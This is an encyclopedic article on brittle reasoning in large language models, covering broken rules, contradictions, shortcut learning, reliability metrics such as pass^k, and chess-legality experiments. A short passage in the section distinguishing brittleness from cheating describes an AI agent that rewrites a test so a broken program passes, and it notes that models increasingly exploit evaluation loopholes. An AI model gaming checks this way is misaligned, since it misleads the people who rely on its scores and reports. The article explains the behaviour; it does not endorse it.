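# Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models: Broken Rules, Contradictions and Shortcuts

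## What is brittle reasoning?

Brittle reasoning is a pattern of failure in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model solves a problem, then fails it when someone changes a detail that should make no difference or asks the same question again. Some researchers use "brittle" more broadly than others. *Brittlebench* (2026), for instance, applies it to models whose results shift with the wording of the prompt, the text a user gives the model.

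Most of the research concerns three kinds of failure. Models break rules set by the prompt or the task, contradict themselves, and answer from a familiar cue when the question requires reasoning. The strongest models of late 2026 still fail in these ways, but far less often than the models of 2022 did.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple connected units with a number called a weight on each connection. In pre-training, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and have it predict each token from the ones before. When a prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months and produces a "base model", which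 developers then refine in post-training. They may train it further on chosen examples, and may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Nobody writes the rules of chess or subtraction into the network, so whatever it does with either comes from training.

The finished model produces text by the same kind of prediction. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. The model then computes again with that token added to the text. Because of the randomness, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Each new token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so an early mistake can carry through to the end.

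Researchers mostly rely on benchmarks to find out what a model can do. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a benchmark as "a curated selection of questions and answers", and observes that researchers tend to report scores as if they were abilities, so that a model that does well on mathematics problems is assumed to be able to reason mathematically. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, object that a single accuracy figure combines language understanding, memorisation, shortcuts and reasoning. Contamination makes scores even harder to interpret, since the test questions may have been in the training data.

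How much a model writes before it answers also greatly affects its accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrated this with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After an example problem that gave only the final answer, the model replied 27. After an example that worked through its steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. The paper called the intermediate steps a chain of thought and the technique chain-of-thought prompting. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the largest models of the day more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematics word problems. Small models gained nothing and wrote fluent steps that made no sense. The simplest version needs no examples, only the instruction "Let's think step by step", according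 to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023).

Prompting of this kind is now largely obsolete, because developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought without being asked. OpenAI's o1 (2024) was the first such model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained another, R1-Zero, with no human-written reasoning to imitate. Fixed rules rewarded the model when its final answer matched the known one or its code ran correctly, and gave a further reward for keeping to the required format. The resulting chains were hard to read and mixed languages, so the company added example conversations and more rounds of training to make *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

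Many current models have a setting for reasoning effort, and some let the user turn reasoning off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces a riddle that shows the difference, about something dark in the morning that lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube", explaining that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. A report that "the model" failed a question is therefore hard to interpret without the model's date and reasoning setting.

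### Three failures

Rule adherence means following the rules of a task, whether the prompt states them or the task fixes them, as in chess. For example, a shop gives a model its refund policy, which allows no refunds after 30 days, and a customer asks for a refund on day 41. In one run, the model works out that 41 days have passed and cites the policy correctly, but grants the refund anyway. In nine other runs, it refuses.

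A model can contradict itself across separate conversations. Given a paragraph about some schoolchildren, it might answer yes when a user asks whether Lena is taller than Omar, and yes again in a new conversation, with the same paragraph, when the user asks whether Omar is taller than Lena. It can also contradict itself within one chain of thought, for example by giving a train's departure time as 9:40 in the second line and 9:20 in the sixth. Cross-step consistency means avoiding both kinds of contradiction. Contradictions help researchers find errors even when nobody knows the right answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that a model is right, because it can make the same mistake both times.

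A model can reach the right answer by a shortcut. Suppose a model adds the numbers in a question because it sees the word "more". If Tom has 5 marbles and finds 2 more, and the model is asked how many he has now, it correctly answers 7. If Tom has 5 marbles, which is 2 more than Sara has, and the model is asked how many Sara has, it answers 7 again, but the right answer is 3. The user could not have predicted this error from the first answer.

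These categories overlap. A model may break a rule by taking a shortcut, for example by playing the usual next move in a well-known chess opening even though a piece now blocks the way. Illegal moves and contradictions are visible in the model's output, but a shortcut is a way of reaching an answer, so researchers have to infer it from what happens when they alter the question.

### Brittleness, inability, ignorance and cheating

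Reasoning is brittle only if it sometimes succeeds. A model that never multiplies two forty-digit numbers correctly, no matter how often it is asked or how the question is worded, simply lacks the ability.

Telling the two apart is hard. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity is displayed on a given occasion. A single pass or failure does not show whether the capacity exists. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstood the question. Similarly, a base model that cannot reply in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right completion than to a wrong one.

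Jiang and Zhai measured the gap with a deliberately simple task. A shuffled list of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" fixes the order of a queue of between 4 and 1,024 people, and the model must answer whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model without a reasoning mode, answered 93.1% of these questions correctly. When the researchers replaced "front" and "behind" with "left" and "right" but kept the underlying orders the same, its accuracy fell to 70.9%. It answered yes to 78% of the left-right questions, although the correct answer was yes only half the time. These errors are hard to attribute to an inability to put things in order.

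Reasoning closed most of the gap. GPT-5.4, a newer model, scored 77.1% on the front-behind version with reasoning off and 99.9% at high effort, and it did almost as well when "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy". In a separate set with queues of 2,048 people, it scored 94.0% at high effort on the first form but only 65.0% on the equivalent one. The researchers also presented the statements differently in that set, so length may not be the only cause of the drop. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge a weakness in the task, which is that the person at the head of the queue appears in just one statement. That statement is enough to answer the question, so a right answer does not prove that the model followed the chain.

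Not knowing a fact is also different from brittle reasoning. A model that doesn't know the year of an obscure treaty may give a different wrong year on each run, which looks like brittleness, but the errors stop when the year is included in the prompt. The refund model, by contrast, already had every fact it needed.

Cheating a grader is different from taking a shortcut. Suppose an AI agent (a model that can act on a computer) is asked to repair a program, and instead rewrites the test so that the broken program passes. The agent gets a passing score for work that is wrong. In the marbles example, the first answer, 7, was correct, but the model reached it by faulty reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now find loopholes in evaluations more often. A high score can therefore mislead either because the model cheated or because it took a shortcut.

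### Where the idea of a shortcut comes from

In the early 1900s a German schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans that tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof. A commission of 13 people found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the horse could see. Hans got 50 of 56 questions right when the questioner was in view, but only 2 of 35 when the questioner was hidden. The horse was responding to small changes in posture that questioners unknowingly made as the taps reached the right number.

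McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found something similar in language models. The models had to judge whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" does imply "The actor paid the judge", but a model can get this right by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. That rule fails on "The actor was paid by the judge", which uses the same words but does not imply that the actor paid the judge. In the standard training set, 2,158 examples fitted the rule and only 261 went against it, so training did little to correct a model that relied on it. All four models they tested, including BERT, then among the best, scored well on the standard test. On cases where the rule gives the wrong answer, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, while guessing would have given 50%. Adding such cases to the training data reduced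 the problem.

A year later, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) described the phenomenon in general terms in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. One network recognised cows by the grass they stood on, and missed a cow on a beach. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by identifying the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and using the hospital's pneumonia rate. In the paper's toy experiment, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of a picture and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the corners and ignored the shapes. Only testing on out-of-distribution pictures, with the shapes moved, could reveal this, because the network could classify every picture of the original kind correctly by position alone.

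These were small networks, each trained for one job. Present models are far more capable, but they have raised the same suspicion. Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes work from the Santa Fe Institute in which reasoning models did very well on analogy-like visual puzzles by using surface-level shortcuts.

### A classification of failures

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, have produced the broadest map of the subject so far. They sort failures by the type of reasoning involved (intuitive, formal, or tied to the physical world) and, more usefully for present purposes, by the nature of the failure:

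- *Fundamental failures* come from the way developers build and train the models, and turn up across many tasks. An example is the "reversal curse", first described in 2023: a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot infer that B is A. Researchers have since tried to cure it by adding reversed sentences to the training data.
- *Application-specific limitations* belong to one domain where people would expect competence, such as working out what another person believes.
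- *Robustness issues* are cases of apparently adequate performance that turns out to be unstable. Someone reorders the options of a multiple-choice question, or renames the characters in a word problem, and the answer changes.

Brittleness as defined above is mostly a matter of robustness, but the categories overlap. The survey classifies cognitive biases, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes first in the prompt, as fundamental in origin and as robustness problems in effect. Its definition of a reasoning failure also covers plain factual errors. Most of the studies it collects tested models from 2025 or earlier, so it is a better guide to the kinds of failure than to how often a current model shows them.

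### The dispute over what it means

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the abilities of AI systems "jagged" because they excel on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks. The report, whose evidence stops before December 2025, listed mathematics that requires novel insight among the things AI could not do. Proofs from 2026 have made that entry out of date, but the abilities are still jagged. *Humanity's First Exam*, a test from Google DeepMind (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), contrasts formally verified results on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis with a question about a picture of coffee mugs. Models from more than one company answered incorrectly when asked how many of the mugs in front had no steam rising from them. On most such tasks, the leading models succeed in at least one of four tries but not always in all four,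 which is more a sign that they use an ability unreliably than that they lack it.

Researchers disagree about what to conclude from brittle reasoning. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told Quanta Magazine his working hypothesis is that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI holds that the company's model reasons as a human would. He dismisses the results of a much-cited Apple study of puzzle-solving, attributing them to a training quirk absent from GPT-5.5 and later models. Several of the researchers interviewed were more cautious than either, and all of them granted that failures in small, open models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones.

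The number of attempts behind each achievement may explain part of the puzzle. A system needs to get a proof right only once, provided that something can check it, while a system handling refunds has to be right every time. Kambhampati and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute both note that many of the most impressive systems run inside ordinary software that verifies their output. That cannot be the whole explanation, though. Bubeck says that OpenAI's 2026 solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, came from the model's own chain of thought without a proof checker. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, one of the three who wrote about the judge and the actor in 2019, is content to avoid the word "reasoning". He told the magazine that one wants a system that can "apply an algorithm reliably", and researchers can test whether a model does so.

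## How is brittle reasoning measured?

Researchers test for brittleness by repeating a question, changing it, or checking the model's work against something else, such as a chess program or one of its earlier answers. Each method detects a different kind of failure, and each can make a model look better or worse than it is.

### Asking the same question again

The simplest test is to run a question several times and count the successes. Two scores summarise the result. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. OpenAI researchers introduced it in 2021 with Codex, an early code-writing model, because a programmer can run several candidate programs and keep one that works. Pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts are correct. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced it for simulated customer service at a shop and an airline, where every attempt has to succeed.

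If a model answers correctly with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance that all k are correct (pass^k) is pᵏ. With p = 0.97 and four attempts, pass@4 is almost exactly 1, because the chance that all four fail is 0.03⁴, less than one in a million. Pass^4 is 0.97⁴, or about 0.885, so about one in nine sets of four attempts includes at least one failure.

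Because p is unknown, researchers estimate pass^k and pass@k from n runs, c of which succeed. The *τ-bench* method counts the possible sets of k runs. With six successes in eight runs and k = 2, there are 28 pairs of runs. Both runs succeeded in 15 of them, so pass^2 is 15/28, or about 0.54. Only one pair consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 27/28, or about 0.96. The benchmark's overall pass^k and pass@k are the averages of these figures over all its questions.

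Because pass@1 averages over questions, it can hide whether a model fails occasionally on every question or always on the same few. Suppose one model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, while another always answers the same 97 questions out of 100 correctly and always fails the other three. Both have a pass@1 of 97%, but pass^4, the chance that four attempts at a question all succeed, is 88.5% for the first and 97% for the second. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that when success rates vary with some condition that the attempts share, pass^k is at least as high as the average success rate raised to the power k. Raising a published pass@1 to the eighth power to estimate pass^8 may therefore make a model look much less reliable than it is.

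Recent models can fail to solve a task consistently even when they can solve it once. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) gave 11 models eight attempts at each task. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 69% of single attempts. It solved 87% of the tasks at least once, but only 44% all eight times. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 5% all eight times. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded on 29% and 28% of single attempts, but Gemini solved 18% of the tasks every time and Kimi 0%. GPT-4o was also inconsistent in 2024, when it solved 61% of *τ-bench*'s retail tasks on one attempt and 25% on all of eight, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026).

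Pass@k overstates a model's usefulness when there is no way to pick out the right attempt. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), a benchmark of questions about medical records, notes that the score does not select a final response. One Qwen3 model there had a pass@4 of 20.5% and a pass^4 of 5.2%, and a doctor with four conflicting answers would still have to work out which to believe. Pass^k mixes ability with reliability, because a model that rarely solves a task will rarely solve it three times in a row. *SEATauBench* (2026) tries to separate the two by dividing pass^3 by pass@1, so a model that solves few tasks but solves them consistently still scores close to 1.

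Many studies run each question only once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) says that papers often report pass@1 as their only score, too often base it on a single run, and rarely state how many runs they used.

### Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test released in November 2026, consists of elementary questions. A model has to answer them and close variants of them correctly every time.

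Kelly and colleagues began with social-media posts in which people had shared silly mistakes by new models. They used these posts and other lists to build a pilot set of 500 prompts, sorted the prompts into 23 narrow skills, and wrote new "seed" prompts for each skill. Each seed had to test only one skill, and reviewers had to find it easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to fail. Five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI then tried each seed four times in May and June 2026, and at least one of those attempts had to be wrong. In all, 321 seeds met these criteria.

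*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes an exam of 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. One prompt shows the model a neon sign and asks it to list the colour of the third letter of each word. For every seed, at least three of four human raters answered correctly. The main score, family pass^4, gives credit for a family only if the model gets all four prompts right on all four attempts, a total of 16 correct answers. The models could not search the web or run code.

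Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five got 96% to 98% of single answers right, and all of them scored 100% on family pass@4, which requires only one success in four tries. They averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 97.8% on single answers and 92.4% on whole families. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 73.7% of the families, and the weakest model completed 18.6%. Across the 18 models, the gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

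Astra had 97.8% accuracy and got 16 answers in a row right 92.4% of the time. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have done so only about 70% of the time, so the errors must be concentrated in a few families.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in a picture (31%) or miscounted objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Of the exam's 136 families, 79 include an image. Extra reasoning helped much less on these errors than on text and symbols. The exam is therefore good evidence that current models are unreliable on easy tasks, but only about a quarter of the failures bear directly on reasoning.

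At least one model had already answered each seed wrongly before it was chosen, so the exam doesn't measure how often models fail easy questions in general. Some seeds may have been chosen because of a chance error. If five models were each right 97% of the time, there would be about a 46% chance of at least one error in their 20 combined attempts at a prompt. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, used a stricter filter that excluded any question a leading model could answer. The University of Sydney (2026) gives this as the reason for the low first scores. This kind of selection affects comparisons between models on the same exam less than it affects their absolute scores.

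The human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models' 96% to 98%. Comparing the human figure with family pass^4 would be unfair to the models, because they have 16 chances to make a mistake while a person who answers once has only one.

### Changing the question

Repeating a test cannot detect a model that makes the same mistake or takes the same shortcut every time. To detect this, researchers use two kinds of perturbations.

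Some perturbations, such as a typo or a renamed character, are meant to preserve the answer. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on something that should not matter, unless the perturbation changed the question itself. For example, splitting a word in "greater than" may destroy the comparison that a question depends on.

Some tests use minimal pairs, which are two questions that differ by one small edit and have different correct answers. For example, "The shop closes at five. Can I buy bread there at four?" becomes "The shop closes at three. Can I buy bread there at four?" A model that always answers yes gets half of these questions right, which looks like partial ability, but it never gets both questions in a pair right. Giving credit only when both answers are right exposes this shortcut and lowers the success rate of random guessing from 50% to 25%. Minimal pairs detect shortcuts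 better than edits that leave the answer unchanged, because a model that ignores the edited word will give the same answer to both questions. If the edit also makes the question harder, a drop in accuracy may reflect the extra difficulty, so a careful study includes new questions that are equally hard but don't resemble familiar ones.

### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench*, a framework from Meta, alters the prompts in existing benchmarks without changing the correct answers. It introduces word-level noise such as typos and stray spaces, pads prompts with quotation marks or blank lines, adds text such as a persona or an emotional appeal, and paraphrases. It then estimates how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording.

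The method scores each answer as 1 (right) or 0 (wrong) and splits the variance of all the scores into two parts. Item variance measures how much the average score varies between questions, because some are harder than others. Wording variance measures how much scores vary between versions of the same question, averaged over all the questions. The brittleness score is the wording variance divided by the total variance.

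Suppose a test has two questions, each in four wordings. A model gets the first right in all four and the second in two. The questions' averages are 1 and 0.5, each 0.25 away from the overall average of 0.75, so the item variance is 0.25², or 0.0625. The variance across wordings is 0 for the first question and 0.25 for the second, so the wording variance is their average, 0.125. Brittleness is the wording variance divided by the sum of the two variances, 0.125 / 0.1875, or two thirds.

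Because the score is a share of the variance, it does not measure how often a model fails. If the model had got each question right in three wordings out of four, its accuracy would still be 75%, but its brittleness would be 1, because the questions would no longer differ in difficulty. The same effect explains why wording accounts for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, two well-known sets of multiple-choice questions. The researchers take this as a sign that many models have reached similar levels on these tests, so sensitivity to wording is the main difference left between them.

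The main experiments covered GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, and six smaller open models. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, typos lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 74.0% to 64.7%, and stray spaces lowered Opus 4.5's from 78.6% to 72.2%. The smallest Llama model had the largest drop, losing 21.6 points when the researchers put five quotation marks before and after the prompt. Paraphrasing lowered Opus 4.5's accuracy by at most 0.4 points. In 63% of cases, a single type of change altered the ranking of the six open models, so the order of a leaderboard may depend partly on how the questions were formatted.

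Several of these figures are worst cases. For each group of changes, the headline number is the drop under the most damaging one, and the typo setting gave every word a 50% chance of an error, which is a higher rate than most people produce. The GPT-5 result is also limited because the team ran the model at minimal reasoning effort, as many evaluators do to save computing costs. In that mode, it scored lower on the clean questions than an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which got 81.5%. The paper treats the result as a lower bound on GPT-5's performance. In a separate experiment, chain-of-thought made Opus 4.5 only slightly more robust.

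Scores can also drop for reasons other than faulty reasoning. On HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, word-level noise reduced the Qwen model's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model had copied split words from the prompt into its code, writing "numbe r" instead of "number", so the program could not run even where its logic was sound.

The framework also has trouble separating the effect of wording from chance, because the researchers ran each version of each question only once. If a model gets a question right half the time whatever the wording, one run on each of four wordings will often produce a mix of right and wrong answers, and that variation will be counted as an effect of wording. *Brittlebench* therefore presents its wording variance as an upper bound. To separate the two, a researcher has to run every version several times and add a third term for the variation between identical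 runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also estimates how wording interacts with the choice of model and with temperature, the setting that controls randomness. It requires all versions of a prompt to keep the same content, answer format and reasoning level so that the comparison is fair.

### Checking rules, contradictions and steps

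Some failures can be detected without changing the question. In games and other tasks with exact rules, a program can check the model's answers. A chess program can list every legal move in a position, so it can detect an illegal one without human judgement. It can also do this for positions that no one has seen before, where memorised answers are less useful. Similarly, in the customer-service test *τ-bench*, software checks whether the agent has left the shop's or airline's records in the expected state. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes this method as rigorous and deterministic.

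A rule checker can give wrong results if its rules or reference answers contain errors. *SEATauBench*, for example, used corrected versions of *τ-bench*'s retail and airline tasks. A check on the final state can also miss violations along the way, such as an agent changing a booking before confirming the customer's identity. In chess, a checker may count a legal move as illegal because it is written in an unexpected notation, which makes a formatting error look like ignorance of the rules.

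Logical consistency checks compare a model's answers with each other. If a model gives a 70% chance that a company will go bankrupt this year and a 50% chance that it will not, at least one figure is wrong. But contradictions can come from chance as well as from confused reasoning. If a model answers each of two equivalent yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will contradict itself on 18% of pairs. Researchers therefore need to measure how often the model gives different answers to the same question asked twice before they attribute its contradictions to confused reasoning.

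The last method is to grade each step of a written solution. This can reveal a right answer that rests on two errors that cancel out, or locate the line where a long calculation went wrong. Reasoning models are harder to grade this way because they often correct their own mistakes partway through, so the grader has to separate errors the model later withdraws from errors it builds on. The written steps may also differ from the process that produced the answer, in which case grading them, however accurately, would not measure that process.

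### Contamination, judges and false precision

Contamination can affect any of these tests. If a model has seen the original questions but not the altered ones, its accuracy will drop when the wording changes, even if it handles unfamiliar wording well. The drop then measures memorisation. Developers can also tune their models to the style of a public test without training on its answers. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) attributes rising scores on that exam to such tuning. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 prompts in Humanity's First Exam private for this reason. However, outsiders cannot inspect private questions, and a tester usually has to send them to the company that runs the model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a Google DeepMind trial of evaluations inside cryptographically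 secure environments.

When answers are too varied for a program to check, researchers often use an LLM judge. Judges make mistakes and can give different verdicts on the same answer. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a test of agents for industrial maintenance, runs its judge five times on each attempt and averages the scores. Averaging reduces random errors but does not remove any consistent bias. Bias is a particular worry when a model grades output like its own. In *Brittlebench*, GPT-4o both wrote the paraphrases and rated them, although human annotators checked the ratings.

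The same check shows that high agreement can overstate how good a judge is. GPT-4o gave the same rating as the rounded human average 83% of the time, but about 98% of human ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, so a judge could reach high agreement without telling good paraphrases from slightly worse ones. The correlation between GPT-4o's rankings and the human rankings was only 0.45. Judge errors also distort strict scores more, because a model must pass every check. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers at random, a perfect model will pass 16 checks in a row only 85% of the time.

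Even with perfect grading, a small difference between two models may be due to chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of chance: a model gives different answers to the same question, and a benchmark contains only a sample of the possible questions. Running the benchmark more times reduces only the first. On HumanEval, which has 164 exercises, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant in a simple comparison. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over several runs lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

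These calculations usually assume that the questions are independent, but variants of one question are not. If a model always passed or failed all four variants of a question together, the 544 prompts of Humanity's First Exam would give only as much information as 136 separate questions, and the true margin of error would be twice as wide as the calculated one. Kelly and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole families of variants to calculate their confidence intervals. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes a cruder version of the mistake in research on code generation, where some evaluators apply the pass@k formula to the test cases of a single program as if each were a new attempt. A program that passes nine of its ten tests is one failed attempt, but this method counts it as nine successes in ten attempts.

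## Do models keep to the rules of a game?

Board games are a good test of whether models follow rules because the rules are undisputed, stay the same in every position, and appear many times in training data, and a program can check each move. The test also requires no skill, since a model passes with any legal move, however bad.

In chess, a player whose king is under attack, or "in check", must immediately move the king to safety, block the attack or capture the attacking piece. Any other move is illegal.

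Researchers usually give the model a position as a line of text in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN). FEN describes the board row by row, with letters for pieces and digits for runs of empty squares, so "4k3" is a row with only a black king, on the fifth square. The model has to work out from this string where each piece is before it can apply any rule.

### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested whether models break the rules more often on boards they are unlikely to have seen. They built three sets of 500 positions:

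- *Familiar positions* come from well-known openings. A program searched outward from the start of the game and kept each position that occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games by strong players.
- *Near-familiar positions* come from ten random legal moves by each side. The researchers discarded any that appeared in the database. The boards still resemble the early part of a game, with most of the pieces in play.
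- *Random positions* have the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. The program rejected boards that the rules forbid and boards on which the game was already over.

The prompt contained the FEN string, a request for the best move with a short reason, and a warning that an illegal move would count as a failure. The table shows the share of answers that contained no legal move.

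| Model and setting | Familiar | Near-familiar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5 (2025), minimal effort | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025), lowest setting | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), reasoning off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5 (2025), moderate effort | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

Each model wrote its move twice, once in standard notation ("Nf3") and once as a pair of squares ("g1f3"). The GPT rows use the pairs of squares and the other two rows use standard notation, so small differences between companies mean little. In standard notation, GPT-5 at minimal effort failed on at least 70% of the random boards.

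In one random position, White was in check but had a pawn one step from becoming a queen. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn, and GPT-5 at minimal effort captured a piece with a knight. Both moves were illegal because they left White in check. At moderate effort, GPT-5 recognised the check and made a legal move, but the move gave up a winning position.

Moderate effort eliminated GPT-5's illegal moves on the first two sets and cut them by about four fifths on the third. It also used far more text, averaging about 3,400 tokens on a familiar position and 17,000 on a random one. Pleiss and colleagues also measured the quality of play by how much a chess engine's evaluation dropped after each move, counting an illegal move as a very large drop. Per 1,000 tokens, reasoning reduced the average drop by 22.5% on familiar positions but only 3.8% on random ones. They conclude that chain-of-thought mainly amplifies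 memorisation.

That conclusion is too strong. The total reduction was 77% on familiar positions and 65% on random ones, which is not a large difference. The figures per 1,000 tokens differ so much mainly because GPT-5 wrote five times as much about the random positions, and a person might also spend longer on a strange position.

### Do the illegal moves show that models don't know the rules?

Pleiss and colleagues put more weight on the illegal moves than on the weak ones. Anyone might play worse in an unfamiliar position, because good play depends partly on recognising patterns. But checking whether a move is legal is a short, fully specified procedure that needs no judgement. An agent that has really learned the rules might therefore slow down on an unfamiliar board, but it should not break them more often.

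The rules are harder to follow on the random set than on the other two, contrary to the argument's assumption that they are equally easy to follow on all three. The side to move is in check in 54% of the random positions, compared with 3.4% of the near-familiar ones and 0.4% (two in 500) of the familiar ones. A model that knew every rule except the one about check would look almost perfect on the familiar set but fail often on the random set, even though its knowledge of the rules would be the same on both.

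Checks account for much of the increase in illegal moves on random boards. Depending on the model, between 57% and 97% of the illegal moves on these boards came from positions in check. For GPT-5 at moderate effort, nearly all of them did. It failed on 21.9% of the random boards with a check and 0.9% of those without. Among positions without a check, every model still made more illegal moves on random boards than on near-familiar ones, though by a smaller margin. GPT-4o's rate rose from 32.7% on near-familiar boards to 51.7% on random ones. Unfamiliarity therefore seems to matter, but less than the overall rates suggest.

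Unreadable answers inflate the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, because the researchers counted them as illegal moves. The researchers limited its replies to 1,024 tokens, and 200 of its 500 answers on random boards hit the limit. In all 200, the model had started to reason in prose instead of returning the short, structured answer that the prompt required. Without them, its illegal-move rate falls from 72.0% to 54.3%. The lower figure is not a fair estimate either, since the model may have written at length on the hardest boards. For the other models, unreadable answers made up less than 1% of the total.

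A model may also know the rules but misread the board. The study gave every position as a FEN string, and the software that splits text into tokens may divide an unusual string in ways the model has rarely encountered. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that a system that reasons robustly should be able to read such a string character by character. Misreading the position and misapplying the rules have different remedies, and this experiment cannot distinguish between them.

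No people played these positions either. The researchers cite an experiment in which experts and novices had to detect a particular kind of check on diagrams that showed the pieces either as the usual symbols or as unfamiliar letters. Both groups made errors less than 1% of the time with either kind of piece. Unlike the random boards, that experiment changed how the pieces looked rather than where they stood, and its participants did not have to reconstruct a board from a line of text. Pleiss and colleagues propose a human test on the positions they used, and another on rare positions that match ordinary ones in material and number of legal moves, which would deal with most of the problem of checks.

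### Recognising an impossible board

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence in *Beyond Accuracy* that models misread boards. They asked six models from late 2025 to evaluate chess positions and to decline if a position was illegal. All the models answered without reasoning except Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reasons by default.

One set contained 500 impossible chess boards. Some had two white kings or no black king, and others had a white pawn on the first row or too many pawns. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 96.0% of them, GPT-5.1 90.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 79.2%, Kimi K2 Turbo 74.0%, Grok 4.1 Fast 55.6% and DeepSeek Chat 44.2%. DeepSeek Chat therefore gave a numerical evaluation to more than half of the boards.

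A high rejection rate means little unless the model also accepts legal boards, because a model that rejected everything would score 100%. Another test, in which Hu and colleagues rotated 500 legal positions without pawns by 180 degrees, allows a rough check. The rotation keeps each position legal and its value unchanged. Before the rotation, the six models together declined to evaluate 355 of 3,000 boards. Afterwards they declined 1,367, nearly always on the ground that the position was illegal. In 818 cases the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, although every board had exactly one king of each colour.

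Grok 4.1 Fast wrongly evaluated 222 of the 500 impossible boards. It also declined at least one of the two legal boards in 387 of the 500 rotation pairs, so its refusals were poor evidence that it had found a real violation.

The rotation moves White's pieces to the side of the board where Black's usually stand. Hu and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to read FEN strings in their usual arrangement and could not reliably read them in another. If so, some of the illegal moves on random boards probably also came from misreading the position. The comparison has limits, since the positions were odd even before the rotation and only one of the models used reasoning. The companies may also filter invalid inputs before they reach the model.

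### Illegal moves and unreadable replies

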